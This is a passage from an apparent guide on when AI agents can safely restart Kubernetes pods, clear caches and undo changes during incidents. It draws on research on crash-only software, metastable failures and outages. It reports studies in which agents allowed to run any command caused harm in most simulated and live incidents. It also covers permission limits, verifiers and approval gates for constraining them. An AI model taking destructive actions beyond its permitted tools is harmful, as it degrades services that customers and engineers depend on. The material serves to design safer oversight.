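> Some customers are getting an error at checkout. If this happens to you, please look for a confirmation email before you order again. We will post an update by 03:30.

The advice about the email could prevent double orders, but only if the shop sends a confirmation for every order that went through despite the error. The engineer should check that it does before publishing the draft.

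## When is it safe to restart a single pod?

Restarting the leaking checkout pod would be the agent's first change to the running system. It would probably do no harm, because nine other pods can serve customers in the meantime. The same command on a service with two busy pods could cause a full outage. The risk depends on how Kubernetes replaces a pod, what the old pod holds in memory, and how much extra load the remaining pods can handle.

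### What Kubernetes does during a restart

Kubernetes has no ordinary command for restarting a pod, so a restart tool deletes the pod and Kubernetes creates another to keep checkout at its intended ten pods. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes the sequence. The table applies it to checkout, with invented times for a program that takes about half a minute to start.

| Time | Old pod | Replacement |
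|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Kubernetes marks the pod as terminating, and the load balancer stops choosing it for new requests. The program gets a signal to stop. | Kubernetes creates the pod and picks a machine for it |
| 8 seconds | The program is finishing requests it had already accepted | The container is running and the program is loading |
| 12 seconds | The program exits | Still loading |
| 35 seconds | Gone | The pod passes its readiness check and starts to get requests |

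Kubernetes first sends the program TERM, a signal to stop. A well-written program then completes its open requests and exits. If it is still running after the grace period, which is 30 seconds by default, Kubernetes sends a second signal, KILL, which ends it immediately.

Kubernetes sends TERM at about the same time as it notifies the load balancer to avoid the pod, so a few requests may reach a program that has just stopped accepting them. Teams often prevent this with a command that runs inside the container before TERM and waits five seconds. Kubernetes' *KEP-1669*, a design proposal, describes a worse case, in which the terminating pod was the only one on its machine. Until its next check of the machine, an outside load balancer can keep sending requests there, even though no pod is ready to take them.

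The readiness check is a small test, such as fetching a page, that Kubernetes repeats for as long as the pod runs. If the shop hasn't set one up, Kubernetes treats the pod as ready once its containers are running, and customers get errors from a program that is still loading.

Kubernetes usually starts the replacement pod before the old one has finished shutting down, as in the example in its *Explore Termination Behavior for Pods And Their Endpoints*. But pods for databases and similar programs often have fixed names, such as "orders-0". Kubernetes can't create the new orders-0 until the old one is completely gone, so the gap in service is longer.

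A restart tool should not offer forced deletion, which sets the grace period to zero. Kubernetes then removes its record of the pod without confirming that the program has stopped, and the program may keep running indefinitely. If the program is a payment job, the old and new copies could both charge the same customers.

### Restarting a container in place

When a container crashes, Kubernetes restarts it inside the existing pod, on the same machine. The pod keeps its name, its network address and any temporary files in its shared storage. Deleting the pod destroys those files, and the replacement may start on a different machine, which is useful if the old machine was the problem.

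With a liveness check, Kubernetes can also restart programs that hang without crashing. It restarts the container if the program fails the check too many times. A stricter check might have caught the leaking checkout pod at 1 a.m. without an agent. But if the check is too strict and a slow database makes all ten pods fail it, Kubernetes may restart all ten at nearly the same time.

Kubernetes waits longer each time it restarts a crashing container in place. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the first restart is immediate, and later ones come after 10 seconds, 20, 40 and so on, up to five minutes. The delay resets once the container has run for ten minutes without trouble. During each wait, the pod's status is "CrashLoopBackOff".

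An agent that deletes such a pod removes this protection. The delay applies only to containers within one pod, so the replacement pod's first restart is immediate. If the cause is a missing setting, the new pod will crash too, and an agent that keeps deleting pods can cause crashes much faster than Kubernetes would have allowed.

### Why a disruption budget doesn't stop a deletion

A team can use a pod disruption budget to limit how many of its pods are down at once. The shop might require nine of the ten checkout pods to be available. But Kubernetes' *Disruptions* warns that deleting a pod directly bypasses the budget, so the budget would not stop an agent from deleting a second pod too soon.

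The budget applies to eviction requests, which administrators' tools use to clear pods off a machine before maintenance. The API server compares the number of available pods with the budget. If the budget allows the eviction, the server deletes the pod with the usual grace period. Otherwise it returns a 429 error, and the tool can try again later, as Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* explains. A plain DELETE request skips this check. Engineers can therefore remove a pod when evictions are stuck, but the budget can't stop a program with permission to delete pods from deleting them.

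The agent's restart tool should therefore evict pods. The shop can enforce this by letting the agent's service account create evictions but not delete pods. If several healthy pods fail before an eviction request arrives, the API server rejects the request, because failures count against the disruption budget. It also rejects a second agent's request to evict another checkout pod before the first replacement is ready.

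Eviction also has limits. If a service has no budget, the API server allows every eviction. The budget counts pods that pass their readiness checks, however busy they are, so the API server allows the same restart at 4 a.m. and in the evening rush. The default settings can also block a useful repair. If two checkout pods are failing their readiness checks, only eight are available, and the API server may refuse to evict either of the broken ones. Kubernetes recommends a setting that always allows the eviction of unhealthy pods. The budget doesn't restrict the rollout of a new release, although pods that are down during a rollout count against it.

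### Why killing a program often repairs it

The argument for restarting a program without knowing what is wrong with it predates Kubernetes. Many faults in large services are transient. They depend on unlucky timing or on something that has built up in memory, for example through a leak. A restart clears the memory and returns the program to its starting state, which its developers have usually tested best.

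In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed building programs that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering from a crash. They argued that no large system can avoid crashes, so every program needs reliable recovery anyway, and a separate clean-shutdown procedure adds code that can fail. Shutting down cleanly may not save time either. In an informal comparison, a Red Hat Linux machine took 104 seconds to restart cleanly and 75 seconds to restart after a crash, with no important data lost in either case.

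Crash-only programs need an off switch outside the program, because a program that has gone wrong can't be relied on to shut itself down. Kubernetes' KILL signal is one such switch. The off and on switches both have to be idempotent, so that a recovery tool can use them again when the result of the first attempt is unknown.

A program can be restarted safely only if its designers have prepared for it. Candea and Fox require it to keep all important lasting data in a separate store, such as a database. Programs that call it must stop waiting after a time limit and be able to try again. Each request should carry a label that shows the caller whether it is safe to repeat.

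A year later, in *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested the idea on an auction site modelled on eBay. They changed the software so that they could restart a single component, such as the one that places bids, on its own. They then introduced faults while simulated customers used the site. Restarting only the affected component fixed most of the failures that a full restart fixed, about ten times as fast and with about a tenth of the lost work.

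Candea and colleagues concluded that operators should try a small restart first, even on weak evidence, because a mistaken one causes so little disruption. The argument is weaker for pods because they can take longer to restart. Candea and Fox reported that restarting one component of that kind took less than a second, whereas the checkout replacement in the table takes 35 seconds.

Even a program that meets all the design conditions may be broken after a restart. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* points out that these conditions ensure that a restart loses no data and leaves the data consistent, but not that it cures the fault. A wrong setting, a full disk or a bug that every customer triggers will still be there when the new pod starts.

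### What a restart destroys

Restarting a pod can interrupt requests in progress. If each checkout pod handles 20 requests a second and each takes half a second, a healthy pod has about ten open at once and can easily finish them within the grace period. The leaking pod may have many more because its requests are slow, and KILL ends any that remain after 30 seconds. One of them might have charged a customer's card without yet recording the order. The customer will probably try again, and will pay twice unless the payment system recognises the second attempt as the same order. Restarting a pod two hours into an export of the year's sales loses all that work.

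Restarting a pod also loses whatever the program keeps only in memory. Candea and colleagues found that many commercial servers of the time held customers' sessions there, including shopping carts, so restarting the server emptied the carts. They built two other ways to store sessions for the auction site. One kept sessions in a protected part of the same server program, where they survived the restart of a component but not of the whole program. The other kept them on separate machines, where they survived both. Deleting a pod restarts the whole program, so only the second design would protect the shop's customers when the agent does it.

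To run faster, some programs also delay writing to disk. A customer may see a confirmation while the order exists only in memory, and a sudden restart would then lose the order.

Finally, deleting the leaking pod destroys evidence of the fault. It erases the memory that would show a developer which objects are piling up. It usually erases the log files on the machine too, so the logs survive only if the shop copies them to a central log system. A restart in place loses less evidence, since Kubernetes normally keeps the previous container's log for as long as the pod exists.

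The agent can save the pod's status, recent events, last few thousand log lines and memory graph within seconds. A full copy of the program's memory is more useful for finding a leak, but making one can freeze the program for a minute or more. The copy will also contain customers' data, so the agent shouldn't attach it to a ticket that many employees can read.

If a fault is unexplained, the shop could detach the pod instead of deleting it. Kubernetes uses labels to decide which pods belong to checkout. If the agent changes the faulty pod's label, the load balancer stops sending it traffic and Kubernetes creates a tenth checkout pod, while the old one keeps running for a developer to examine. The cluster needs room for the extra pod, and someone has to remove it later. A program that leaks memory also won't keep running until morning, because Kubernetes will restart its container when it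 reaches the memory limit.

### Whether the other pods can carry the load

While the replacement starts, the remaining pods share its work. If n pods each run at a load of u, taking one away raises the load on the rest to:

new load = u × n / (n − 1)

If ten pods are running at 70% of capacity, restarting one raises the load on the other nine to about 78%. With only two pods at 70%, restarting one leaves the other with 140% of the load it can handle, so at least two in seven requests have to wait or fail. The last column of the table, found by rearranging the formula, gives the highest load at which a restart keeps the remaining pods at or below 85%, a limit chosen for illustration.

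| Pods in the service | Load on the rest after removing one, from 70% | Highest safe load before the restart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 68% |
| 3 | 105% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 140% | 42.5% |

The overload may outlast the restart. Candea and Fox warn that callers who resend their requests can overwhelm a component while it is recovering and make it fail again. (The next section explains how an overload can sustain itself.)

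In the checkout incident, nearly all the requests that reach the leaking pod already fail, so deleting it does customers very little further harm. But the other nine pods still have to handle its tenth of the traffic. If customers whose orders fail are already trying again, the increase will be smaller because the healthy pods are already receiving some of those retries.

The agent can avoid losing capacity during the restart by adding an eleventh pod to the existing ten, waiting until it is ready, and then restarting the faulty one. This takes half a minute longer and needs spare room in the cluster. It is a poor choice if the database is the bottleneck, since another pod opens more connections to it.

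The formula also applies only when the other pods are healthy. If all ten have been leaking memory since Tuesday's release, the other nine may be close to failing too, and the extra work could make them crash. The agent should check the memory graphs of all ten before it restarts one.

### How much harm agents do with and without limits

A restart can also disturb other services. In the Alibaba traces that Bindschaedler analysed, it could typically disturb eight of them. His system uses such traces to work out which services need to restart together and in what order, starting with those that others depend on. It requires an agent to drain traffic from any service with more than 20 callers before restarting it. In 79% of the simulated faults, only one service needed to restart, though that restart could still disturb many callers.

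Three agents work on each incident. The first diagnoses the fault using read-only tools. The second, the planner, writes a plan from the seven permitted actions, giving the service and details such as the grace period for each step. The microkernel, which carries out the plans, rejects any plan that touches a service outside the group, conflicts with another repair or lacks permission. It returns the reason, and the planner gets up to three attempts to fix the plan. The third agent, the verifier, then approves or rejects any plan the microkernel accepts.

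Bindschaedler compared this system with one in which the agent could run any command and another in which it could choose only from the seven actions, without a verifier. He simulated 100 incidents for each design and also ran live tests by introducing faults into a small demonstration social network.

| What the agent could do | Harm in simulation | Harm in live tests | 95% interval for the live rate |
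|---|---|---|---|
| Run any command | 77% | 90% of 30 incidents | 74% to 98% |
| Choose from the seven actions | 24% | 0% of 30 | 0% to 12% |
| The same, with a verifier | 4% | 0% of 50 | 0% to 7% |

The restricted agents again caused no harm in another 100 live incidents, 20 each of failed pods, broken network links, overloaded processors, memory shortages and slow disks. They also caused no harm in 25 incidents on a second application, for hotel bookings.

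The gap between the first row and the others is too large to be chance, but it is weaker evidence about the agents companies would use today. The tested agents ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023, and newer models may do less damage with unrestricted commands. Bindschaedler doesn't break down what the unrestricted agents did, so the 90% could reflect one repeated mistake or several different ones.

A harm rate of zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because Bindschaedler counted harm only if the service got worse than it had been in the minute before the agent acted. By then the fault had normally already degraded the service, so a restart that achieved nothing would count as harmless. The interval around the estimate also matters, because if the true rate were 7%, an agent that restarted something every night would cause about 25 harmful incidents a year.

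The live tests can't show whether the verifier helped, because the agents without one also caused no harm. In 90 repeat runs, the verifier approved every plan. The evidence that it helps comes from the simulation, whose harm model Bindschaedler adjusted to match agents' behaviour.

The test systems had ten and eight services and handled about 30 requests a second. The whole social network was therefore about as large as the area that one restart typically affects at Alibaba. Bindschaedler hadn't tested the system under heavy traffic, when losing a pod is most dangerous.

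His agents were also often slower than Kubernetes. In a comparison of 15 incidents, services that Kubernetes restarts quickly recovered in about 10 seconds without an agent and about 23 seconds with one, including 13 seconds for the model's reasoning. For services that receive traffic directly from customers, where Kubernetes was slow to detect the fault, recovery took 75 seconds without an agent and 73 with one. An agent should therefore leave a pod alone if Kubernetes is already restarting it. The leaking checkout pod is a better case for an agent because it never crashes. The alternative there is an engineer who needs several minutes to reach the desk, so a 13-second delay hardly matters.

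### A restart that a person approved

*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which an engineer approved a restart that failed. An AI agent examined an alert, looked for related changes in the metrics and checked the logs. It then recommended restarting a task, the equivalent of a pod in Google's own system. The engineer read the plan, thought it looked solid and told the agent to proceed.

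The restart fails. The agent finds that this is the only job failing in its group of machines, which suggests the machines are fine and the problem is in the job's program or settings. The engineer points the agent to the source code, and in under two minutes it traces the outage to a logic error in a recent configuration change. It drafts a fix that reverses the change, and the service recovers after the engineer approves the fix.

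The agent could have compared the job with its neighbours and read the list of recent changes before the restart, since both checks are read-only. The engineer could also have asked for these checks. The approval gate added a delay and didn't catch the error, probably because restarts are so familiar that the plan seemed reasonable. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas don't say how long the failed attempt took or whether it made anything worse, and one staged incident isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers miss such mistakes.

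They still want a person to approve every change, because a command can be safe in one state of the system and unsafe in another. For example, they say rolling back a program to an earlier version is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving new settings. They expect the approval requirement to loosen as confidence in the agents grows.

### Low-risk repair or change to availability?

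The Kubernetes project treats pods as disposable and recommends that developers design for restarts at any time, without warning. Routine maintenance depends on this, because updating a machine evicts its pods without each team's approval. If checkout can't survive the loss of one pod in ten, the next update will expose the problem even if the shop has no agent. On this view, there is little reason to ask an engineer to approve a restart at 3 a.m.

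Waghmare and Sufi put any change to availability in R3, the class of actions that need approval every time. There is a good argument for their caution. An agent restarts pods during incidents, when capacity may already be short and the diagnosis may be wrong, whereas maintenance is normally planned and done when a service is healthy.

However, R3 does not distinguish between the only pod of a payment service and one of ten checkout pods. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class treats availability categorically, and suggest that ratings might improve if they included preconditions. Their experiments covered files, code repositories, databases and browsers, so they provide no evidence about pods.

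The scheme already lets a company lower the class of an action like this in its own environment if it records the reason. The shop could rate restarting one checkout pod as R2 (compensable) under certain conditions and set the pre-approved budget at one restart a night. Any other restart would stay in R3 and need approval.

### Conditions for an unattended restart

The program around the model should check the conditions, because a model that has settled on a restart may overlook a reason against it. For checkout, the rules could be:

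| Condition | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The pod is stateless | Checkout is on a list of services whose owners have confirmed that they keep carts and orders elsewhere | Ask for approval |
| The other pods have room | The other nine are ready, and their load would stay below 85% | Add a pod first, or ask |
| No rollout is under way | Nobody has changed the release or the settings since the pod started | Ask, and show the change |
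| The evidence is safe | The status, events, logs and memory graph are in storage outside the pod | Save them, then check again |
| The agent hasn't done this already | No agent has restarted a checkout pod in the past 12 hours | Wake the engineer |

Few people remember everything a program keeps in memory, so the owners should test the first condition before they confirm it. They can delete a checkout pod on a quiet weekday afternoon and watch for lost carts and failed orders.

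The third condition covers more than a release in progress, because a replacement pod isn't always an exact copy. Many programs read their settings only when they start. If someone made a bad change to a setting yesterday, the ten running pods still work normally with the old value, but any new pod picks up the bad one. A restart would then replace a slow pod with one that can't start. The agent can detect this risk by checking whether the settings changed after the pod started.

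The limit on repeated restarts has to count restarts across all pods in the service. Every replacement pod gets a new identity, so a limit of one restart per pod would never stop the agent. The service-wide limit also has to count restarts by all agents together, or two agents allowed one restart each could restart two pods.

After the restart, the agent should confirm that the replacement is ready and that the error rate has returned to normal. If the replacement isn't ready after two minutes, the agent should wake an engineer and leave the other nine pods alone. Deleting another pod to see whether its replacement starts would only reduce capacity further.

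If the pod was leaking memory, the agent should check the replacement after the restart. The old pod's memory began to climb at midnight and caused errors by 3 a.m., so a replacement that leaks at the same rate will fail at about 6 a.m. The agent can look at the new pod's memory graph at 4 a.m. and estimate when it will reach the limit. If that is before the team starts work, the agent should tell the on-call engineer in time to prevent more errors. It should file a bug in either case, since nightly restarts can hide a leak for months.

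## When is it safe to clear a cache?

Suppose a developer corrects the prices of 300 shoes in a shop's database, but an hour later customers still see the old prices. The shop's programs check a cache before the database, and the cache still holds copies of the old prices. The agent could delete those copies. The next request for each shoe would then find nothing in the cache (a "miss"), so the program would read the correct price from the database and store a fresh copy in the cache.

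Clearing a cache can overload the database, even though the cached data comes back by itself. Until it does, the database has to answer every request that the cache used to answer. Molisha Shah's *AI SRE* (2026), a guide from the software company Augment Code, nonetheless puts clearing a cache first in a list of "reversible, low-risk actions" that teams can start with.

### How much work the cache saves the database

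In the evening, the shop's programs together make 10,000 read requests a second. The cache answers 95% of them (its hit rate), leaving 500 for the database, which can serve 2,000. If the agent clears the whole cache, all 10,000 requests go to the database, five times what it can handle.

Deleting only the shoe prices is much safer. If they draw 2% of the requests, that is 200 a second, of which 10 were already misses. The other 190 now reach the database too, for a total of 690. In general:

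database load = R × [(1 − h) + h × f]

Here R is the number of requests per second, h is the hit rate, and f is the share of requests that go to the cleared entries. The formula assumes those entries had the same hit rate as the rest.

| Share of requests that go to cleared entries | Database reads a second | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 25% |
| 2% | 690 | 35% |
| 10% | 1,450 | 73% |
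| 16% | 2,020 | 101% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 500% |

These loads occur just after the cache is cleared. If the database keeps up, they fall quickly, because the most popular entries are requested first and so return to the cache first. Refilling the whole cache takes longer. With a million entries and a database that can handle 1,500 extra reads a second, it would take at least 11 minutes.

A fall in the hit rate from 99% to 98% doubles the load on the database, though it looks trivial on a graph. Momento's *The biggest miss in your cache hit rate* therefore recommends watching the miss rate, which would double from 1% to 2%.

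Companies accept this dependence on the cache because it saves money. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache with a 90% hit rate lets the operator serve 3,000 requests a second, but the database can't handle that load if the cache fails.

### Why the overload can continue

After a cache is cleared, the database may be slow for a few minutes and recover as the cache refills, or it may never recover. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that keeps itself going after its original cause, the trigger, is gone.

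When the cache is empty, the database can get more requests than it can serve, so it answers slowly. The shop's programs stop waiting after, say, one second. A program that has given up doesn't store the answer in the cache, so the next request for the same item also has to go to the database. Programs and customers also retry, which adds requests. The database is then busy with work that nobody is waiting for, and the cache stays nearly empty.

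Huang and colleagues reproduced this with a web application, a MySQL database of 34.6 million entries and a much smaller cache. They deleted the most popular cached entries and watched for an hour to see whether the system recovered. At low traffic, it recovered even after they wiped the whole cache. As traffic rose, smaller deletions were enough to keep it failing for the full hour. When programs waited two seconds instead of one before timing out, more answers arrived in time to refill the cache, and it took a larger deletion to cause a lasting failure.

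The researchers also give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone:

safe load = normal capacity / (largest increase in work × largest loss of capacity)

Emptying the shop's cache multiplies the database's work by 20, because the database then handles all requests instead of 5% of them. If programs retry a failed request at most twice, retries can triple that work. The database can handle 2,000 reads a second, so the safe load with a full cache is 2,000 / (20 × 3), or about 33 database reads a second. That is 667 requests a second to the shop. The agent could therefore clear the whole cache at 4 a.m., when the shop gets 600 requests a second, but not in the evening. This holds only if the overload doesn't reduce the database's capacity in some other way, and no load is safe if programs retry without limit.

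Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is only a symptom of a system whose parts each react sensibly to trouble but make things worse for the others. Their main example is a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally gets 30. After a long enough surge, it spends its time answering retries of requests it has already served, and the backlog grows without end. They suggest keeping retries in a separate queue and serving original requests first. This means that, besides keeping spare database capacity, the shop could protect itself by letting its programs store a late answer in the cache even if the customer has stopped waiting.

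It is unclear how often clearing a cache causes such a failure. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that were, or plausibly were, metastable. They list a degraded cache among the triggers for only one, a 2021 outage of Microsoft's Azure DNS that lasted over an hour. A failure rate can't be calculated from these figures because companies rarely publish reports about minor failures, and never about a cache that an engineer cleared without trouble.

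### Outages that involved an empty cache

The closest precedent for an agent that clears caches is an outage at Facebook in September 2010, because an unattended repair program caused most of the damage. According to Facebook (2010), the program replaced invalid configuration values in the cache with values from a database. Then someone changed the value in the database to one that the program treated as invalid. Every client tried to fix it at once, overwhelming the databases with hundreds of thousands of queries a second. When a query failed, the client treated the error as another invalid value and deleted the cache entry, which caused more queries.

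Correcting the original value didn't end the outage. Engineers had to turn off the whole site, let the databases recover and then readmit users slowly. Facebook was down for about two and a half hours. Deleting the cached copy would have worked if the error had been only in the cache, so an agent should check the source before it deletes the copy.

Maintenance can clear a cache unintentionally, as happened in Slack's February 2022 outage. Engineers were upgrading a program on each machine, and every restart made a cache machine briefly disappear. Nolan (2022) explains in *Slack's Incident on 2-22-22* that other software then put an empty machine in its place and wiped the old one before it could return. Engineers had upgraded half the machines the week before without trouble, but the next round coincided with the day's peak traffic, and the hit rate fell until the database could no longer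 refill the cache.

Slack's engineers paused the upgrade early, but by then it made no difference. They recovered by limiting how many users could connect. They first raised that limit too far, which overloaded the database again, so they lowered it and then raised it in smaller steps. An agent could easily make the same mistake of treating two successful clearings as proof that the third is safe.

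Slack's database was also split into parts called shards, and one common kind of miss required querying all of them. The formula above counts only one read per miss. If the shop's database had 16 shards and each miss on a shoe price had to query all of them, 190 extra misses would cause 3,040 queries.

The problem recurred on 3 March 2026, when a bug made GitHub's cached settings expire for every user at once, and the system recalculated and rewrote them all. About 40% of requests to github.com failed at the peak (GitHub, 2026). The bug was in a change meant to reduce the load from this cache. A month earlier, GitHub had cut the lifetime of cached settings from 12 hours to two. The shorter lifetime seemed harmless over a weekend but, according to GitHub, helped overload a central database on the Monday. Shortening a cache's lifetime is like continually clearing part of it, so an agent that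 may not clear a cache shouldn't be free to change its lifetime either.

During an outage of Google's Gemini assistant in June, engineers raised the lifetime of some cached data from one minute to 20 instead of clearing the cache. They also limited traffic to the busiest parts of the database. When traffic rose, the hit rate had fallen to 50% and database calls had increased more than tenfold, according to ilert's *Gemini*, a vendor's summary of Google's incident report. With longer lifetimes, users see old data for longer. Uber reports that its engineers were tempted to extend cache lifetimes and that this led to more stale values.

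### Stores that hold the only copy

Everything so far applies only if the database has the original data. Some stores that engineers call caches hold data the database doesn't have. Redis, a popular program for keeping data in memory, often holds copies of database query results, but developers also use it for data that exists nowhere else.

Sessions are the most common example. Companies that keep shopping carts outside the pod often put them in Redis. Clearing Redis would log every customer out and empty the carts. If the company also queues unsent confirmation emails there, customers would never get them.

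Deleting a lock can do more damage. A lock is an entry that a program creates to show it is already working on something. If the agent deletes the lock for tonight's payment job, a second copy of the job may start and charge the same customers again. The same store may also hold the record that the payment system uses to detect a repeated order.

In another arrangement, called write-behind, programs write new data to the cache, which passes it on to the database later. *Database Foundations*, a set of study notes, warns that a crash can lose any data the cache hasn't yet passed on. Clearing the cache would lose that data too.

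GitHub's incident on 5 March illustrates how much can depend on such a store. A configuration fault disrupted the Redis cluster that coordinates Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. At the peak, 95% of job runs failed to start within five minutes, and the average delay was half an hour. Nobody had cleared the store, and GitHub doesn't report losing the queue. An agent that wiped such a store might erase the queue, leaving no jobs to work through afterwards.

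A store's name is poor evidence of what it holds, and its settings are only slightly better. A true cache can discard old entries when it is full, so if a store is set to refuse new data instead, its owners probably need what is in it. The only reliable method is for the owners to list which groups of entries a program can rebuild, and from where. The agent should treat anything not on the list as the only copy.

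### From one key to a worldwide purge

A cache stores each entry under a name called a key, such as "price:shoe-1187". The agent can delete one key, a group of keys, or an entire cache. It can also delete the copies of a site's pages and images held by a content-delivery network (CDN), a company that stores them on machines around the world to keep them close to customers.

| What the agent deletes | Where the extra load goes | What can go wrong |
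|---|---|---|
| One key | The database, usually one read | A very popular key causes many identical reads at once |
| A group, such as all shoe prices | The database, in proportion to the group's traffic | The pattern matches too much, as "price" would match every product |
| A whole store | The database, for every request | Lasting overload; loss of sessions, queues and locks in the same store |
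| A CDN's copies | The shop's own web servers, then the cache and the database | Many locations ask for the same files at once |

Clearing even a single key can cause a spike in load. If the shop's front page gets 2,000 requests a second and takes 50 milliseconds to rebuild, about 100 requests arrive before the first rebuild finishes, and each one starts its own rebuild.

Purging a CDN may also achieve nothing if the old page is stored somewhere else. It could be in the customer's browser, which a purge doesn't reach, or in the shop's own cache, from which the CDN would fetch it again. Some servers include a Cache-Status header in their replies. It shows which caches took part in answering a request, as Willison describes on his weblog, and the agent can read it before deciding what to delete.

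### A safe way to clear part of a cache

For the shoe prices, the agent's clearing tool could work as follows:

1. **Check the source.** Confirm that the owners list these entries as rebuildable. Then compare some cached prices with the database. If they match, clearing won't help, and if the database is wrong, the cache will only fill with wrong prices again.
2. **Estimate the load.** The formula gives 690 reads a second. The tool refuses any clearing that would take the database above 1,000, half its capacity.
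3. **Clear in portions.** Delete 30 of the 300 entries, wait until the miss rate is back to about 5%, and continue.
4. **Merge simultaneous refills.** When several requests miss the same key, let one of them query the database while the others wait for its answer or get the old value.
5. **Watch the database.** Track its response time and errors as well as the number of reads, since some reads cost far more than others.
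6. **Stop at a threshold.** If reads pass 1,000 a second or responses take twice as long as before, delete nothing more and wake an engineer.

The threshold has to be well below capacity because, as Slack's engineers found, stopping late may not help. In another experiment, which involved retries and no cache, Huang and colleagues cut a database server's processing power by 80%. The system recovered when the cut lasted nine seconds, but not when it lasted ten. An agent that needs 13 seconds to reason about a graph is too slow to stop in time, so the tool should stop by itself.

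The shop has to build merging into its programs in advance, and merging can also cause trouble. Honeycomb's *Incident Review* describes a program at the monitoring company that locked the entire cache each time it refilled one missing entry, so unrelated requests could pile up. The shop should make each request wait only for the entry it needs.

In some cases, the tool can read the 300 correct prices from the database and write them over the old ones instead of deleting anything. This takes 300 reads and causes no misses, but it works only if the tool writes entries exactly as the shop's programs would. After a database failure, Honeycomb reloaded a cache by manually marking its entries as just written, and the product then showed customers wrong information about how fresh their data was.

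### Is clearing a cache low-risk?

Shah's guide is right that some caches are safe to clear. Its term "application cache" may refer to a small store inside one program, and emptying that puts about as much load on the database as restarting one pod. The guide also recommends limiting how far an agent's mistakes can spread. But it calls clearing a cache reversible, even though no command can restore the deleted entries.

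Clearing a cache isn't quite restartable either, meaning safe to repeat, because clearing it again five minutes later throws away everything that has refilled since. Bindschaedler's seven permitted actions don't include clearing a cache, but companies can add it if they declare its effect type, how to recover from it and which resources it locks. The effect type that fits best is compensatable, with refilling as the recovery step. The lock should cover the database as well as the cache. Otherwise, two agents could clear two caches in front of the same database, each relying on the same spare capacity.

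The shop could let its agent clear rebuildable keys and small groups without approval, through a tool that enforces the load limit. Emptying a whole store or purging the entire CDN should need approval, and the request should include the estimated load on the database. An engineer who might approve "clear the product cache" without much thought during the evening rush would probably stop if the request added "this will send the database 10,000 reads a second, and it can serve 2,000".

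## Which changes can an agent undo, and when does undo fail?

An agent can't undo restarting a pod or clearing a cache, but it can undo some other common repairs, for example by removing pods it has added or lifting a limit it has set. It can try these reversible repairs when the diagnosis is uncertain and undo them if the service doesn't improve. The reversal can still fail if nobody saved the old state, if a colleague has since built on the change, or if the effects have already reached customers.

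### Five changes and their inverses

The table covers five repairs an agent might make to checkout. The third uses a feature flag, a setting that switches part of a program on or off without a new release. Bindschaedler's seven permitted actions include the other four repairs.

| Change | Inverse | What to save first | What remains after the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two pods | Remove two pods | The old number of pods | The cost of running them, and any requests cut off when they stop |
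| Drain traffic from a group of machines | Return the traffic | Each group's share of the traffic | Slow responses at first, because the caches there have emptied |
| Switch off a feature flag | Switch it on again | Which customers had the feature | Orders that customers placed, or gave up on, without it |
| Limit the request rate | Restore the old limit | The old limit, or a note that there was none | Customers whom the limit turned away |
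| Return to the previous configuration | Reapply the newer one | Both versions in full | Whatever programs did under the older settings |

Even restoring a saved pod count can cause harm if something else has changed the count since. Suppose the agent raises the checkout service from ten pods to twelve. Traffic then grows, and the autoscaler, a Kubernetes program that adjusts the number of pods to the load, raises the count to fifteen. If the agent now restores the saved count of ten, it removes five pods while traffic is high. The agent should restore the saved count only if the current count is still twelve.

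An agent has to save the old state because the new state usually doesn't contain it. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards, the settings contain only the 60. If there was no timeout setting before, undoing the change means deleting the setting, so the agent also has to record whether it existed. A rate limiter is harder to remove cleanly when it is one of several filters that each request passes through in order, because the undo also has to restore that order.

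Sah and colleagues had a language model write 600 changes to an agent's own prompts, tools and settings, each with its own undo. They tested each undo from dozens of starting states. Of the 478 changes that worked as intended, 197 (about 41%) failed this recovery test. None of the failures came from tasks that only changed configuration values. Most of the failures happened because the available undo commands couldn't do what was needed, such as restore a sequence or a file. A program with full information could repair 48 of the 197 with the original commands and 191 with a larger set.

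These changes affected an agent's own software, not a live cluster, so the 41% figure doesn't estimate how often undo fails in live operations. But a team that tests only whether a repair works would have accepted all 197.

### Why rolling back software is harder

Returning to an earlier release also replaces one version with another, but it can undo more than the faulty change because a release usually contains many people's work. Suppose a developer introduces a bug on Monday that miscalculates shipping costs, and nobody notices until Thursday. By then the team has released 20 more changes to checkout, including one that closes a security hole. Going back to last Friday's version corrects the shipping costs but reopens the hole.

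Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. A pull request is a proposed code change that others review before it is added to the program. They expect the problem to get worse as AI tools speed up coding, because dozens of changes may follow a faulty one before anyone notices the fault.

Data can also prevent a rollback. If Monday's release started storing addresses in a new format, the previous version may be unable to read any order placed since. Careful teams make sure the previous version can read the new data, but an agent can't assume its team has done this. Kubernetes' rollback command restores the earlier description of the pods, including the program version, but not settings stored in separate objects or anything in the database.

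Google's engineers recommend two alternatives. One is to put new code behind feature flags, so that an operator can switch off the faulty part and keep the other 20 changes. This helps only if the developers added the flag in advance. The other is to fix forward by releasing a small patch written by AI. A patch keeps everyone's work but adds new code to a service that is already failing, so it needs more review than a return to a version that ran for weeks.

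Before proposing a rollback, an agent can list every change between the current version and the target. If the faulty change is the only one, there are no intervening changes to worry about, but if there are 21 changes, the engineer should see the list. When Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade their agents, they similarly require a rollback suggestion to name the exact program and version.

### From an undoable mail server to GoEx

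In 2003, server operators had almost nothing like a word processor's undo command. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, cite studies attributing roughly 20% to 50% of outages to operators' mistakes. They built a mail server whose undo has three steps: rewind, repair and replay.

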